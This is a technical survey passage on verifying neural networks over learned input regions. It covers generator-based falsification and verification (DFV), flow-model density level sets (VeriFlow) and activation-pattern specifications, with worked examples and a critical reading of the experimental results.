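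Toledo and colleagues' method, DFV (distribution-based falsification and verification), restricts inputs to the outputs of a generative model. They took the idea from ordinary software verification, where engineers often model a program's environment and check the program only on inputs that the model can produce. An image generator learns from unlabelled examples, so nobody has to write it by hand. It is also a neural network, so an existing verifier can process it together with the network under test. But a learned generator may produce some unrealistic inputs and miss some real ones.

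### Two kinds of generator

A generative model turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into an output that resembles the training data. Engineers usually draw each number independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder receives an image x and returns a small cloud of latent vectors, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder receives a vector from this cloud and tries to redraw x. Training minimises

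> reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z|x) is the cloud for x and N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution over latent vectors. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Without this term, the encoder could scatter the clouds far apart, and a random vector might land in a gap where the decoder had never practised. After training, the engineer discards the encoder and feeds random vectors to the decoder.

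A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator, and has no encoder. The generator turns random vectors into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

According to Toledo and colleagues, GANs tend to produce sharper images but leave out part of the distribution, whereas VAEs cover more of it but produce blurry images. A GAN is therefore more likely to give an under-inclusive region, and a VAE an over-inclusive one.

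### How DFV works

DFV starts with a network N and a property P of its output. It then has four steps:

1. Train a generator G on the kind of data that N should handle. With a VAE, G is the decoder.
2. Connect the output of G to the input of N, which gives a single network that computes N(G(z)).
3. Limit every coordinate of z to the range from −c to c, because verifiers need a bounded region.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that N(G(z)) satisfies P for every z in this cube. If it returns a counterexample z, run z through G to get the image.

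The input region for N is now the set of images G(z) with z in the cube. If the engineer also has a written condition on the image, they can restrict the property to those z whose image meets it.

For the two sensors, suppose that a generator has learned from mostly mid-range readings and computes

> x1 = 0.5 + 0.15·z1 + 0.01·z2
>
> x2 = 0.5 + 0.15·z1 − 0.01·z2

Changing z1 moves the pair along the strip, and z2 sets the disagreement between the sensors, since x1 − x2 = 0.02·z2. Substituting this into Network A's function, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), gives ReLU(0.02·z2 − 0.5). With c = 3, the ReLU's input never exceeds −0.44, so the output is always 0 and the property holds. This removes the spurious violation at (1, 0) without anyone having to write an explicit constraint that the sensors agree.

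Network B, which computed ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.7), becomes ReLU(0.3·z1 − 0.7). The property holds with c = 2, but with c = 3 the output can reach 0.2, at the possible pair (0.95, 0.95). The square for c = 2 contains 91% of the latent vectors the generator would draw, so a proof that covers most of a learned distribution can still miss a real fault in its rarer part.

### Tests on clothes and a drone

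Toledo and colleagues first tested DFV on a small classifier for FashionMNIST, a data set of greyscale 28 × 28 pixel images of clothes. They wrote 20 properties that apply to every input. Ten of them depend on the label the network assigns. For example, if the network labels an image a sneaker, it must rank "sandal" above "shirt". The other ten are similar but apply regardless of the label.

Four falsifiers and three verifiers ran on each property five times, with and without a generator, with a one-hour limit per run. The generator was a VAE with two latent dimensions, and c was 3. Its decoder had only one hidden layer of 24 neurons so that all the tools could run on it. Two of the verifiers accepted only ReLUs, so Toledo and colleagues replaced the decoder's final sigmoid, a smooth curve that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, with a straight line that two ReLUs cut off at 0 and 1.

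Without the generator, the falsifiers' counterexamples looked like static, and the verifiers' had larger patches of similar pixels but no recognisable shape. With the generator, most counterexamples at least roughly resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

To measure the difference, Toledo and colleagues trained a second, larger VAE. It reconstructed each counterexample 100 times, and they averaged the similarity between the reconstructions and the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. An image unlike the training data should score low. The median score was under 0.1 for counterexamples found without the generator and above 0.6 for those found with it.

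This is good evidence that DFV removes static, but weaker evidence that the remaining images are realistic. The generator and the model that scored its images were both autoencoders trained on the same data, and one autoencoder may easily reconstruct another's smooth images. DFV's counterexamples tended to score higher than the median real test image. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the distribution, but it could also mean that the score favours smooth images. They acknowledge that their choice of score and their own visual judgement could be misleading, and propose asking other people to rate the images.

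Most tools found fewer counterexamples with the generator. The most successful falsifier, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. It found a counterexample in 85 of 100 attempts without the generator and in 71 with it.

For at least one property, the tools found counterexamples only with the generator, which left them two numbers to vary. They missed these violations when they varied all 784 pixels directly. A smaller region can therefore help a falsifier find real faults as well as exclude spurious ones.

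The generator also made some proofs possible. No verifier proved any property over all images, but one of them, nnenum, proved 25 problems with the generator in place. There were only 20 properties, so the count must include repeated attempts and may represent as few as five properties. Each proof covers only the images that a 24-neuron decoder can generate from two numbers, and few real photographs of clothes exactly match one of those images.

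The second test used DroNet, a network with more than 475,000 neurons that steers a small drone using 200 × 200 camera images. The test's ten properties require the drone to fly nearly straight when the predicted risk of collision is low, and allow sharper turns as the risk rises. The verifiers could not handle networks of this size, so Toledo and colleagues used only PGD, again with five attempts for each property.

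| Inputs to DroNet | Successful attempts out of 50 | Properties violated out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any image | 50 | 10 |
| Images from a VAE | 28 | 6 |
| Images from a GAN | 9 | 2 |

The similarity score was at most 0.11 without a generator and at least 0.42 with one. The GAN's images also scored well, so a resemblance between two autoencoders can't explain the whole improvement. The GAN's images were sharper than the VAE's but had fewer recognisable road features.

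The table also shows how much the result depends on the generator. At least four properties failed on images from the VAE but apparently not on those from the GAN. Perhaps the VAE's blurry images caused spurious violations, or perhaps the GAN left out real scenes in which DroNet fails. PGD may also have missed violations among the GAN's images. We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

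### How much of the distribution the cube contains

The bound c determines which latent vectors the proof covers. Toledo and colleagues start from a Euclidean ball of radius c around the origin and state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is the probability that a single normally distributed number lies within five standard deviations of its mean. A latent vector has several coordinates, and its distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of their squares, so this distance grows with the number of dimensions.

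The probability that z lies in the ball is the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is at most c², where d is the number of latent dimensions. In two dimensions this is 1 − exp(−c²/2). For the cube, every coordinate must lie between −c and c, so the probability is that of a single coordinate lying in this range, raised to the power d.

| Latent dimensions | Ball, c = 3 | Cube, c = 3 | Ball, c = 5 | Cube, c = 5 | Share of the cube's volume inside the ball |
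|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% | 100% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9996% | 99.9999% | 79% |
| 8 | 65.8% | 97.9% | 99.84% | 99.9995% | 1.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 76.3% | almost 0 | 99.994% | almost 0 |

The claim is nearly right in two dimensions but completely wrong in 100, where a typical latent vector lies about 10 from the origin and the chance of drawing one within 5 is roughly one in 10^15. To contain 99.99994% of the distribution, the ball would need a radius of about 5.4 in two dimensions, 6.6 in eight and 13.6 in 100.

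In practice, DFV uses the cube that encloses the ball, because the tools available in 2021 accepted only linear conditions. The cube still contains 99.994% of the distribution in 100 dimensions, so the slip has little effect on what the proof covers, at least for c = 5.

The problem with the cube is its corners, which in 100 dimensions with c = 5 are 50 from the origin, five times as far as a typical latent vector. The ball of radius 13.6 around the origin contains virtually every latent vector the generator will ever draw, but fills less than one part in 10^26 of the cube. The decoder has not been trained on nearly all the rest of the cube, so nothing makes its output there look like a real image.

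Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, warn of this problem even in two dimensions. They compare the point (1, 1) with (3, 3), a corner of the square that DFV used for FashionMNIST. The probability density at (3, 3) is about 3,000 times lower, and they expect images from such remote points to look unrealistic. Their own test generator therefore penalises latent vectors far from the origin. A verifier treats every point in the square alike, so one meaningless image in a corner is enough to prevent a proof.

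A generator with two latent dimensions can only produce a two-dimensional surface of images, which excludes almost all static however large c is. But the corners of the latent region can still produce a different kind of meaningless image, such as a shape that doesn't match any garment.

Toledo and colleagues also varied c for a VAE with eight latent dimensions. At c = 0.25, PGD succeeded in 25 of 100 attempts, although the cube contains only about two millionths of the distribution. At c = 1.25, where the cube contains 15%, it succeeded in 95. The median similarity score fell from 0.80 at c = 0.25 to 0.68 at c = 1.25 but was back above 0.75 at c = 4, so by this measure the images did not get steadily worse as the cube grew. However, the score again came from an autoencoder, and PGD may have found its violations without going near a corner of the cube.

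All these percentages describe vectors drawn at random from the normal distribution. Byun and colleagues point out that the encodings of real images may follow a different distribution, because training only pulls them towards the normal one. A cube that contains 99.99% of the normal distribution may therefore contain a smaller share of the encoded training images. Byun and colleagues train a second VAE on the encodings to reduce this mismatch. The decoder's reconstructions also differ from the real images.

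An engineer could cut off the corners with extra linear conditions. If the verifier can handle nonlinear conditions, the engineer could instead write the ball directly in VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows them. With a flow model, a generator that also maps images back to latent vectors, the engineer could bound the region by the probability density of the images.

### Where the correct answer comes from

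The FashionMNIST properties only compare scores, so DFV didn't need labels for the generated images. But to prove that a classifier is right, an engineer needs a label for every image in the region.

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, had a simple solution two years before DFV. They trained a separate GAN for each digit, so that every image from the generator for 8 should be an 8, and connected each GAN to the classifier. They then defined robustness with two numbers, ε and δ. If G_k is the generator for digit k, the classifier N is robust when, for every k,

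> the probability that N(G_k(z′)) = k for all z′ within ε of a random z is at least 1 − δ

where ε limits the change in each coordinate of z. For each random z, this requires a proof over a small cube in latent space, but the definition tolerates a share δ of failures.

This tolerance is reasonable. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four of the images were unreadable or misidentified. If a generator draws unreadable digits 4% of the time, even an ideal classifier can't always return the intended label, so it would almost certainly fail DFV's requirement that the property hold for every z.

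Measuring this kind of robustness was too slow in 2019. One check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network, and a decent estimate needed tens of thousands of checks. At a minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore searched for violations instead, and separately estimated how often the classifiers labelled generated digits correctly.

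Three ordinary classifiers scored about 99.8% on the MNIST test set and around 99% on digits generated by GANs. When the GANs were also trained on rotated, slanted and shifted digits, the classifiers' scores on generated digits fell to about 93%. The classifiers had not been trained on such digits, so this drop may show a real weakness, though some of it may come from poorly generated images.

Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two sets of GANs on separate halves of a larger collection of digits and got nearly the same results with both. This suggests that which training images are sampled matters little when the collection is large and the type of generator stays the same. The drop to 93% and the difference between the two DroNet generators show that the kind of data and the kind of generator matter much more.

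A conditional GAN instead takes the intended label as an input. The one in the competition's cGAN set takes a distance and four random numbers, and generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead at that distance. To check the generator itself, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested value.

α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems in 2026, eight with a proof and 12 with a counterexample. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, far more than a 24-neuron decoder, though each problem allows only small ranges for the distance and the random numbers. A counterexample here has two possible causes. The generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, or the second network may have misjudged a correct drawing. An engineer who uses a conditional generator to verify a controller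 faces the same doubt about every violation.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use actions recorded in a driving simulator as the correct outputs. They train a VAE on the accompanying camera images and label each image's encoding with its action. They then divide the latent space into convex polytopes (shapes with flat sides), one for each kind of action. They use α,β-CROWN to check, for example, that the decoder followed by the controller produces a left turn for every latent vector z in the left-turn polytope. To cover changes in conditions, they retrain the VAE with brightened, rotated, shifted or blurred images.

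These polytopes fit the data better than one cube around the origin, and people can understand a region that represents "left turns". But if the encodings for left turns form two separate groups, the convex polytope also contains the space between them, where the images may show something else or nothing recognisable. The recorded action may also be one of several safe actions, or a mistake.

A network that recognises objects can also define the region, as in the runway example. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) allow neural networks to appear inside a logical specification. To require that a car stop at stop signs, an engineer can write that whenever a recognition network detects a stop sign, the driving network must brake. Existing verifiers can process such a specification, but on its own it doesn't exclude noise. The recognition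 network may label some static as a stop sign, and a verifier that searches the whole pixel space may well find it. An engineer can prevent this by adding a generator, so that the verifier considers only generated images and the property applies to those the recognition network labels as stop signs.

### Learning how real images change

*Toward Certified Robustness against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator to extend the small neighbourhood of a real example. The generator takes a real image and a latent vector describing a change, and returns the changed image. In the competition's version, the images are MNIST digits and the change is a slant. Another network calculates the average change for the given digit, and the region is a ball of latent vectors around this average. The classifier must label every resulting image correctly.

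The label comes from the original image, so the engineer doesn't have to trust a generator to draw an 8 from scratch. The region can also include a slanted version of the digit, which lies far outside any small ball around the original in pixel space. The drawback is that the property is local again, so each proof covers only one digit image and one kind of change. The engineer also needs examples of that change to train the generator.

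Their work also handles the S-shaped function that DFV had to replace. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a thesis that includes the study as a chapter, describes a solver that encloses the curve between straight lines and tightens them when they are too loose. In the 2026 competition, six tools settled all 72 problems in this set, 64 with a proof and eight with a counterexample.

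## Using a density model to keep only likely inputs

With a VAE or a GAN, an engineer can limit the latent vector z, but the model doesn't give the probability density of the resulting image. VAE training also doesn't ensure that unusual images come from latent vectors far from the origin. *VeriFlow* replaces the generator with a flow model, which can generate inputs and also calculate the density of any input. The engineer can then limit verification to, say, the most likely 90% of inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues published two versions with different experiments, the first in 2024 and the second at AAAI 2026.

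### Flow models and level sets

A flow model is an invertible network F that turns a latent vector z into an input x = F(z) with the same number of coordinates. Its inverse F⁻¹ turns any input back into its latent vector. An engineer can therefore use F⁻¹ to check whether a real photograph belongs to the region, a check that DFV lacks.

To generate an input, one draws z from a simple base distribution with density p_B. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

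> p_D(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F⁻¹ at x, called the Jacobian. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F⁻¹ enlarges a tiny volume around x. If F squeezes a patch of latent space into a tenth of its volume, the same probability occupies less room and the density is ten times higher. Training adjusts F so that the training examples have as high a density as possible.

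An upper density level set contains every input whose density exceeds a threshold t. Lowering t enlarges the set, so one can choose t to give the set any probability q. The resulting set, U(q), is an attractive input region because it covers a share q of the learned distribution in the smallest possible volume. Researchers disagree about whether high density is the right test of an in-distribution input.

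### Turning a level set into linear conditions

A verifier can't easily use the condition p_D(x) > t, because the density of an image is a complicated function of its pixels. VeriFlow avoids this by making |det J(x)| a constant C. Then p_D(x) = C·p_B(z), so p_D(x) exceeds t exactly when p_B(z) exceeds t/C. F therefore maps each level set of the base distribution onto the level set of the input distribution with the same probability.

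This fails if the determinant varies. Suppose z is a single number with density ½e^(−|z|), and F leaves negative numbers unchanged but divides positive ones by 10. In latent space, the density is 0.18 at −1 and 0.07 at 2. After F, the density at −1 is still 0.18, but the density at F(2) = 0.2 is 0.68. The less likely latent value maps to the more likely input, so an interval around zero in latent space no longer maps to a level set of the density of x.

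The base distribution determines the shape of the latent level set. The usual choice is independent standard normal variables, whose joint density falls with Euclidean distance from the origin. The level sets are then balls defined by z1² + … + zd² ≤ r², which is not a linear condition. VeriFlow instead uses a base distribution whose density depends only on either the L1 norm or the L∞ norm of z. If the density decreases as the norm grows, the level set contains all z with a norm below some r.

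For the L∞ norm this is a box, −r ≤ zᵢ ≤ r. For the L1 norm it is a diamond with its corners on the axes, which a solver can describe by adding a helper variable aᵢ for each coordinate:

> aᵢ ≥ zᵢ and aᵢ ≥ −zᵢ for every i, and a1 + … + ad ≤ r

In either case, r is the q-quantile of the norm, so a fraction q of latent vectors have a norm of at most r.

The L1 norm doesn't seem to worsen the model's fit to images. In the 2024 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues tried one normal and two L1 base distributions on MNIST, and both L1 distributions led to a higher average log-density on the test images. The normal distribution did best on one of three two-dimensional toy data sets.

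### A flow for the two sensors

VeriFlow keeps the determinant constant by using additive coupling layers, which come from *NICE* (2014). Each layer splits the coordinates into two groups, leaves the first unchanged, and adds a function m of the first group to the second. Subtracting the same function inverts the layer, so m can be any network. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise linear, which a solver like Reluplex requires.

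For the two sensors, we can write a flow by hand that scales z1 and z2 and then applies one coupling layer:

> x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·z1
>
> x2 = m(x1) + 0.01·z2, where m(x1) = x1 − 0.1·ReLU(x1 − 0.7)

The function m describes a second sensor that reads slightly low above 0.7. The inverse is z1 = 10·(x1 − 0.5) and z2 = 100·(x2 − m(x1)), so the Jacobian is

> first row: 10, 0
>
> second row: −100·m′(x1), 100

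where m′ is the slope of m, which is 1 below 0.7 and 0.9 above. The determinant is 10·100 − 0·(−100·m′(x1)) = 1,000. The slope is the only entry that changes with x, and the zero in the top right corner cancels it.

Let the base density be ¼e^(−|z1|−|z2|), so each coordinate has a Laplace distribution. The density of a pair of readings is then 250·e^(−|z1|−|z2|), and the probability that the L1 norm |z1| + |z2| is at most r is 1 − (1 + r)·e^(−r). For r = 4, this probability is about 91%.

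| Readings (x1, x2) | Latent vector (z1, z2) | L1 norm | Density | In the 91% level set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 1 | 92 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.53) | (0, 3) | 3 | 12 | yes |
| (1, 0.97) | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.7 | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, −97) | 102 | about 10^−42 | no |

The verifier receives the linear conditions for r = 4 and a network that applies the flow and then Network A or B. For Network A, x1 − x2 never exceeds 0.04 in this region, so the output is always 0 and the property holds. For Network B, the sum of the readings is largest at z = (4, 0), where the readings are 0.9 and 0.88. The output there is 0.08, which is within the limit of 0.1, so the property holds here too.

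With r = 5, the level set has a probability of 96% and includes the boundary point (1, 0.97), where Network B outputs 0.27. The verifier finds a real fault, and the engineer also learns that the fault lies outside the most likely 91% of the learned distribution.

### What a constant determinant costs

For images, VeriFlow stacks several blocks. Each block applies a learned invertible linear map, then a coupling layer, then the inverse of the map. The map mixes the coordinates, so the coupling layer can act on learned combinations of them rather than only on fixed groups. The determinants of the map and its inverse cancel, and one last linear map sets the overall constant C. A full linear map of a 784-pixel image has about 615,000 weights, so the 2026 version applies a small map at every pixel position instead.

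Many other flows use affine coupling layers, which also multiply the second group by factors that depend on the first. This makes the determinant vary and the flow more expressive. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that flows with a constant determinant and a normal base distribution cannot approximate every distribution, however large the network. For a distribution with two separate peaks, even the best such flow gives the peaks the wrong densities. Its density also has only one peak, like the normal base distribution, so a thin bridge of high density connects the two real peaks.

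F is continuous and the latent level set is a single piece, so the input region is a single piece too. If the data form two separate clusters and the region reaches both, it must also contain a path of inputs between them, which verification then has to cover. Training one flow per digit, as Abu Zaid and colleagues do for their verification experiments, avoids paths from a 3 to an 8, but not paths between 7s written with and without a bar.

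Draxler and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to learn the distribution of the latent norm, which is possible even after training, and VeriFlow's 2026 version does this. This change can correct the densities, but the region remains in one piece. The other remedy is to use a base distribution with several peaks, which could remove the bridges. The latent level set could then consist of several pieces, and the verifier would have to check each one.

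The level-set theorem also applies only to the density the flow has learned, which may differ from the true one. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) compared latent norms with true densities on data from a mixture of two normal distributions, whose density is known. Less likely points had larger latent norms in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions when the flow had a constant determinant. This relation did not hold at 128 dimensions for a flow with a variable determinant, although the two flows estimated the densities about equally well.

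The same study replaced variable flows with constant ones in three programs that detect defects in photographs of industrial products. On one standard data set, two of the programs detected defective images better on average, and the third did about as well as before. These programs apply the flow to features that another network extracts, so the result is weaker evidence about flows on raw pixels.

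### The 2024 experiments with small digits

The first version of VeriFlow uses MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Each flow has three coupling layers and learns one digit. The classifier under test has an accuracy of about 90%, and the verifier is Marabou 2, a constraint solver.

The property requires the classifier's confidence to exceed 17 whenever it labels an image a 7, and a similar property covers 8. Confidence here is not a probability but the score of the chosen label minus a tenth of the sum of the other scores. Marabou's counterexamples looked like static when the input could be any image. They looked like a 7 and an 8 when the input had to come from the 1% level set of the flow for that digit. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that an engineer can learn more about the classifier's weaknesses in use from the counterexamples that look like digits.

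The images support this conclusion, but they show only a few counterexamples to what the researchers call a toy property. The images also became less typical when the researchers kept the level set fixed and changed the confidence threshold. A proof over the 1% level set would cover at most 1% of the learned distribution, so such a small region is better suited to finding realistic faults than to giving assurance.

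A second test examined unusual digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues wanted the classifier to have low confidence in the tail of the distribution, where it has seen few examples. The paper describes the region as the 9% tail left after cutting off the most extreme 1%, which would be the inputs between the 90% and 99% level sets, but a few lines later it calls the region the most typical 1%. The counterexamples were again static without the flow, but with it they were odd but recognisable images of a 0 and a 9 that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

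Abu Zaid and colleagues regard this high confidence as a fault, but it may be justified for a strangely drawn 0 that anyone can read. The flow made the counterexamples meaningful, but someone still has to decide how the network should handle them.

### The corners of a level set

The 1% level set should contain only very typical digits, but in the 2024 experiments it also contained latent vectors that often produced unrealistic images. Abu Zaid and colleagues attribute this to the region's geometry, because solvers tend to return extreme points and the extreme points of an L1 ball are its corners.

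In 100 dimensions, the L1 norm of a random Laplace vector is the sum of 100 absolute values that average 1, so it is nearly always close to 100. Even the 1% level set therefore has a radius of about 78. It includes points near the corner where one coordinate is 78 and the other 99 are zero, although the largest coordinate of a random vector is usually around 5. The flow assigns a point near this corner a higher density than 99% of the vectors it would generate, but it has learned nothing about that part of the space.

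DFV's cube has the same kind of problem, but there an engineer can attribute it to the cube not being a level set of the normal distribution. In VeriFlow, the corners belong to the level set by definition, so describing the set more exactly can't remove them.

Abu Zaid and colleagues try to reduce the problem with a base distribution whose L1 norm varies more widely, following a log-normal distribution. The corners of its 1% level set lie at about 31 times the average coordinate of a typical latent vector, compared with 78 times for the Laplace distribution. For the 99% level set, the log-normal corners are farther out, at about 320 times compared with 125 for the Laplace. The log-normal base therefore suits a search for faults among the most typical inputs better than a proof that should cover nearly all inputs.

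An L∞ base distribution would give a box, which is easier for bound propagation to handle. However, Abu Zaid and colleagues report that first experiments with it ran into problems with the quality of the fit.

### Checking the region against real images

The 2026 version adds statistical tests of whether the flow has learned the right distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues run real images through F⁻¹ and compare the resulting latent vectors with the base distribution. Because the base density depends only on the norm, they test separately whether the vectors' norms and directions are distributed as the base distribution requires.

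For the norms they use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

> maximum over r of | share of real images with latent norm ≤ r − probability of norm ≤ r under the base |

For full-size images of the digit 0, the share of real images inside any given radius differed from the intended probability by at most 3.75 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). Results for the other digits were similar, though for some of them the difference was significant.

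The second check, called radiality, failed. Positive and negative values should be equally common in each latent coordinate, but only about half of the 784 coordinates passed this test, even with a strict correction for the number of tests. Another test, of how each vector's total size is divided among its coordinates, gave a p-value of practically zero.

The norms can be right even when the directions are wrong. If every real pair of sensor readings had a positive z1, the diamond around the origin could still contain the right share of real pairs at every radius, but its left half would contain none. Similarly, Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the level sets learned for their digits have about the right probability but probably also contain out-of-distribution inputs.

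They accept such over-inclusive regions because a proof still covers the real inputs, but spurious violations, the problem VeriFlow was meant to solve, remain possible. The tests also don't show that the region contains all the most likely images. A region with the right total probability could leave out some likely images and contain some less likely ones.

If the norms show a moderate mismatch, with a p-value between 0.0001 and 0.05, Abu Zaid and colleagues recalibrate the radius on held-out data, meaning real images not used in training. To get a 90% region from 1,000 such images, an engineer computes their latent norms and uses the 900th smallest as r. The region then contains 90% of the held-out images, even if the base distribution would have given a different radius. A proof over the region is stronger than a test on those 900 images because it also covers infinitely many other inputs.

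Recalibration changes only the size of the region, so it can't remove the empty half of the diamond in the sensor example. If the flow gives some real images very large norms, reaching 90% coverage may require a region that contains far more noise.

*Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing* proposes another way to check a flow in latent space. The method computes a p-value for each held-out image and tests whether these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model fits. A recalibrated version of the test can also flag a single input as out-of-distribution. An engineer could use this version to screen the counterexamples a verifier returns.

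### One proof in place of many

Local robustness needs a separate proof for every image. The 2026 version proposes a global form that uses the flow to supply the images:

> for every z in the latent level set of probability q, and every x′ within ε of F(z), the classifier gives x′ and F(z) the same label

This property requires the classifier to give every image in the region the same label. The region is connected, so one can move from any image in it to any other in steps shorter than ε, and no step may change the label. If the flow were trained on all ten digits, any classifier that used two different labels in the region would violate the property, however accurate it was. The definition makes sense for a flow that has learned a single class, and the experiment uses only the digit 0.

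Abu Zaid and colleagues state that a proof over the level set of probability q also gives local robustness for a share 1 − q of the data set, but this share should be q. They define the set as having probability q, use q when they explain recalibration, and write on their conference poster that a q% level set covers q% of the data. For q = 0.9, the proof would therefore cover 90% of the images, not 10%. The mistake may come from the density threshold t, which is the 1 − q quantile of the densities. If 90% of inputs have a density above t, then t is the 10% quantile.

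In the experiment, a flow with one coupling block feeds a two-layer classifier with 91% accuracy. With ε = 0.001, Marabou proved the global property in 3.7 seconds, about the time it needed for 170 single-image proofs. α,β-CROWN could not handle the global property, but it could complete about 160 single-image proofs in the same time. With ε = 0.1, the property failed, and the global search for a counterexample took about as long as 23 single-image searches with Marabou or seven with α,β-CROWN. The MNIST test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so at these rates one global proof would take much less time than checking them all.

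The proof covered less than 1% of the intended level set. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that Marabou behaved erratically when the specification contained several networks, so they restricted the inputs to a small box. They took the images for the single-image proofs from the same box, which makes the comparison of times fair for that box, but they acknowledge that the times may be too low for the full set. Enlarging the box would not solve the problem, because in 784 dimensions any box that fits inside an L1 ball fills less than one part in 10^338 of the ball's volume.

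The value of ε was also too small to turn one ordinary 8-bit image into another.

In the 2024 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues compared Marabou with ERAN, a bound propagation tool, on the small digits, again using only part of the 1% level set. As the classifier grew from one layer to 15, both tools' times rose roughly in proportion to its depth. When the input region grew, Marabou's time rose much faster, reaching the 200-second limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. For the full level set, the break-even point could therefore be far above 170 images, and Marabou might not finish at all.

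## Defining the region by the network's own activations

A decoder or a flow model adds a second network to the proof, and the verifier has to work through both. The network under test already holds some information about which inputs belong together, because two pictures of a 1 can differ in hundreds of pixels and still activate nearly the same neurons. Some researchers therefore choose a set S of familiar activations and define the input region as

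> R = { x : g(x) is in S }

where g(x) lists the values that some of the network's inner neurons take on input x. Mathematicians call R the preimage of S under g. It is still a set of inputs, but nobody has to describe it in pixels.

### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues record only whether each neuron is on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero). A neural activation pattern for a label lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and the rest can be either.

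The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running every training image of a 1 through the network and counting how many switch each neuron on. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if at least a share δ of the images switch it on, and off if at most a share 1 − δ do. With δ = 0.99, a neuron that is on for 99.5% of the images must be on, and a neuron that is on for 60% can be on or off.

Lowering δ fixes more neurons and so shrinks the region. The effect is stronger than the number suggests, because an image drops out of the region if it disagrees on even one fixed neuron. Added up over all ten digits, the counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images are:

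| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

The 84% in the abstract is for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, the highest of the ten digits. The lowest is 71%, for the digit 8. Some mismatches may be labeling errors, since a few images look more like the digit whose pattern they follow than like their official label.

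An activation pattern is easy to encode in a constraint solver such as Marabou. The solver represents each ReLU as b = max(a, 0). This becomes b = a and a ≥ 0 for a neuron that must be on, and b = 0 and a ≤ 0 for a neuron that must be off. These conditions are linear, so fixing a neuron also removes a case split.

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every image in the pixel space that follows the pattern for 1. The pattern covered 84% of the test images of that digit, while balls around the training images contained none.

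With δ = 1, the regions are too large. For any pair of digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an image that follows both digits' patterns. The classifier gives such an image only one label, so the property fails for at least one digit in every pair, and therefore for at least nine of the ten digits. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no image follows two patterns.

They also combined patterns with balls, restricting the region to images within ε of x0 that follow the pattern for x0's label. For CIFAR-10, they took seven images whose ordinary ball was known to contain a counterexample and tested each against a single wrong label. The table gives the number of images for which they found a proof.

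| Radius ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The claim that patterns make the verifiable bound ten times larger on CIFAR-10 depends on the three proofs in the bottom right corner. These proofs cover only the part of the ball of radius 0.12 that follows the pattern, and the full ball still contains the known counterexamples. The part covered may be small, since on MNIST a δ of 0.90 excluded 92% of the test images.

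### Fixing fewer neurons

Many of the fixed neurons may be unnecessary for the proof, and freeing them would enlarge the region. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, try three ways of finding them. The most thorough frees one neuron at a time, reruns the verifier, and fixes the neuron again if the proof fails. A faster method frees random groups of neurons. Another looks at adversarial images that the network mislabels, and keeps the neurons whose states on those images differ from the pattern. For the digit 0 the results were:

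| Method | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test images that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial images | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Coverage of nearly 99% is a large improvement, with two caveats. First, the study accepts a pattern if the property holds for all images that follow it, but also if it holds only for those that also lie in a ball around an example. If the MNIST proofs are of the second kind, they cover far fewer images than the last column suggests. Second, the original pattern for the digit 1 covers only 70% of test images here, compared with 84% in the 2023 study with the same δ.

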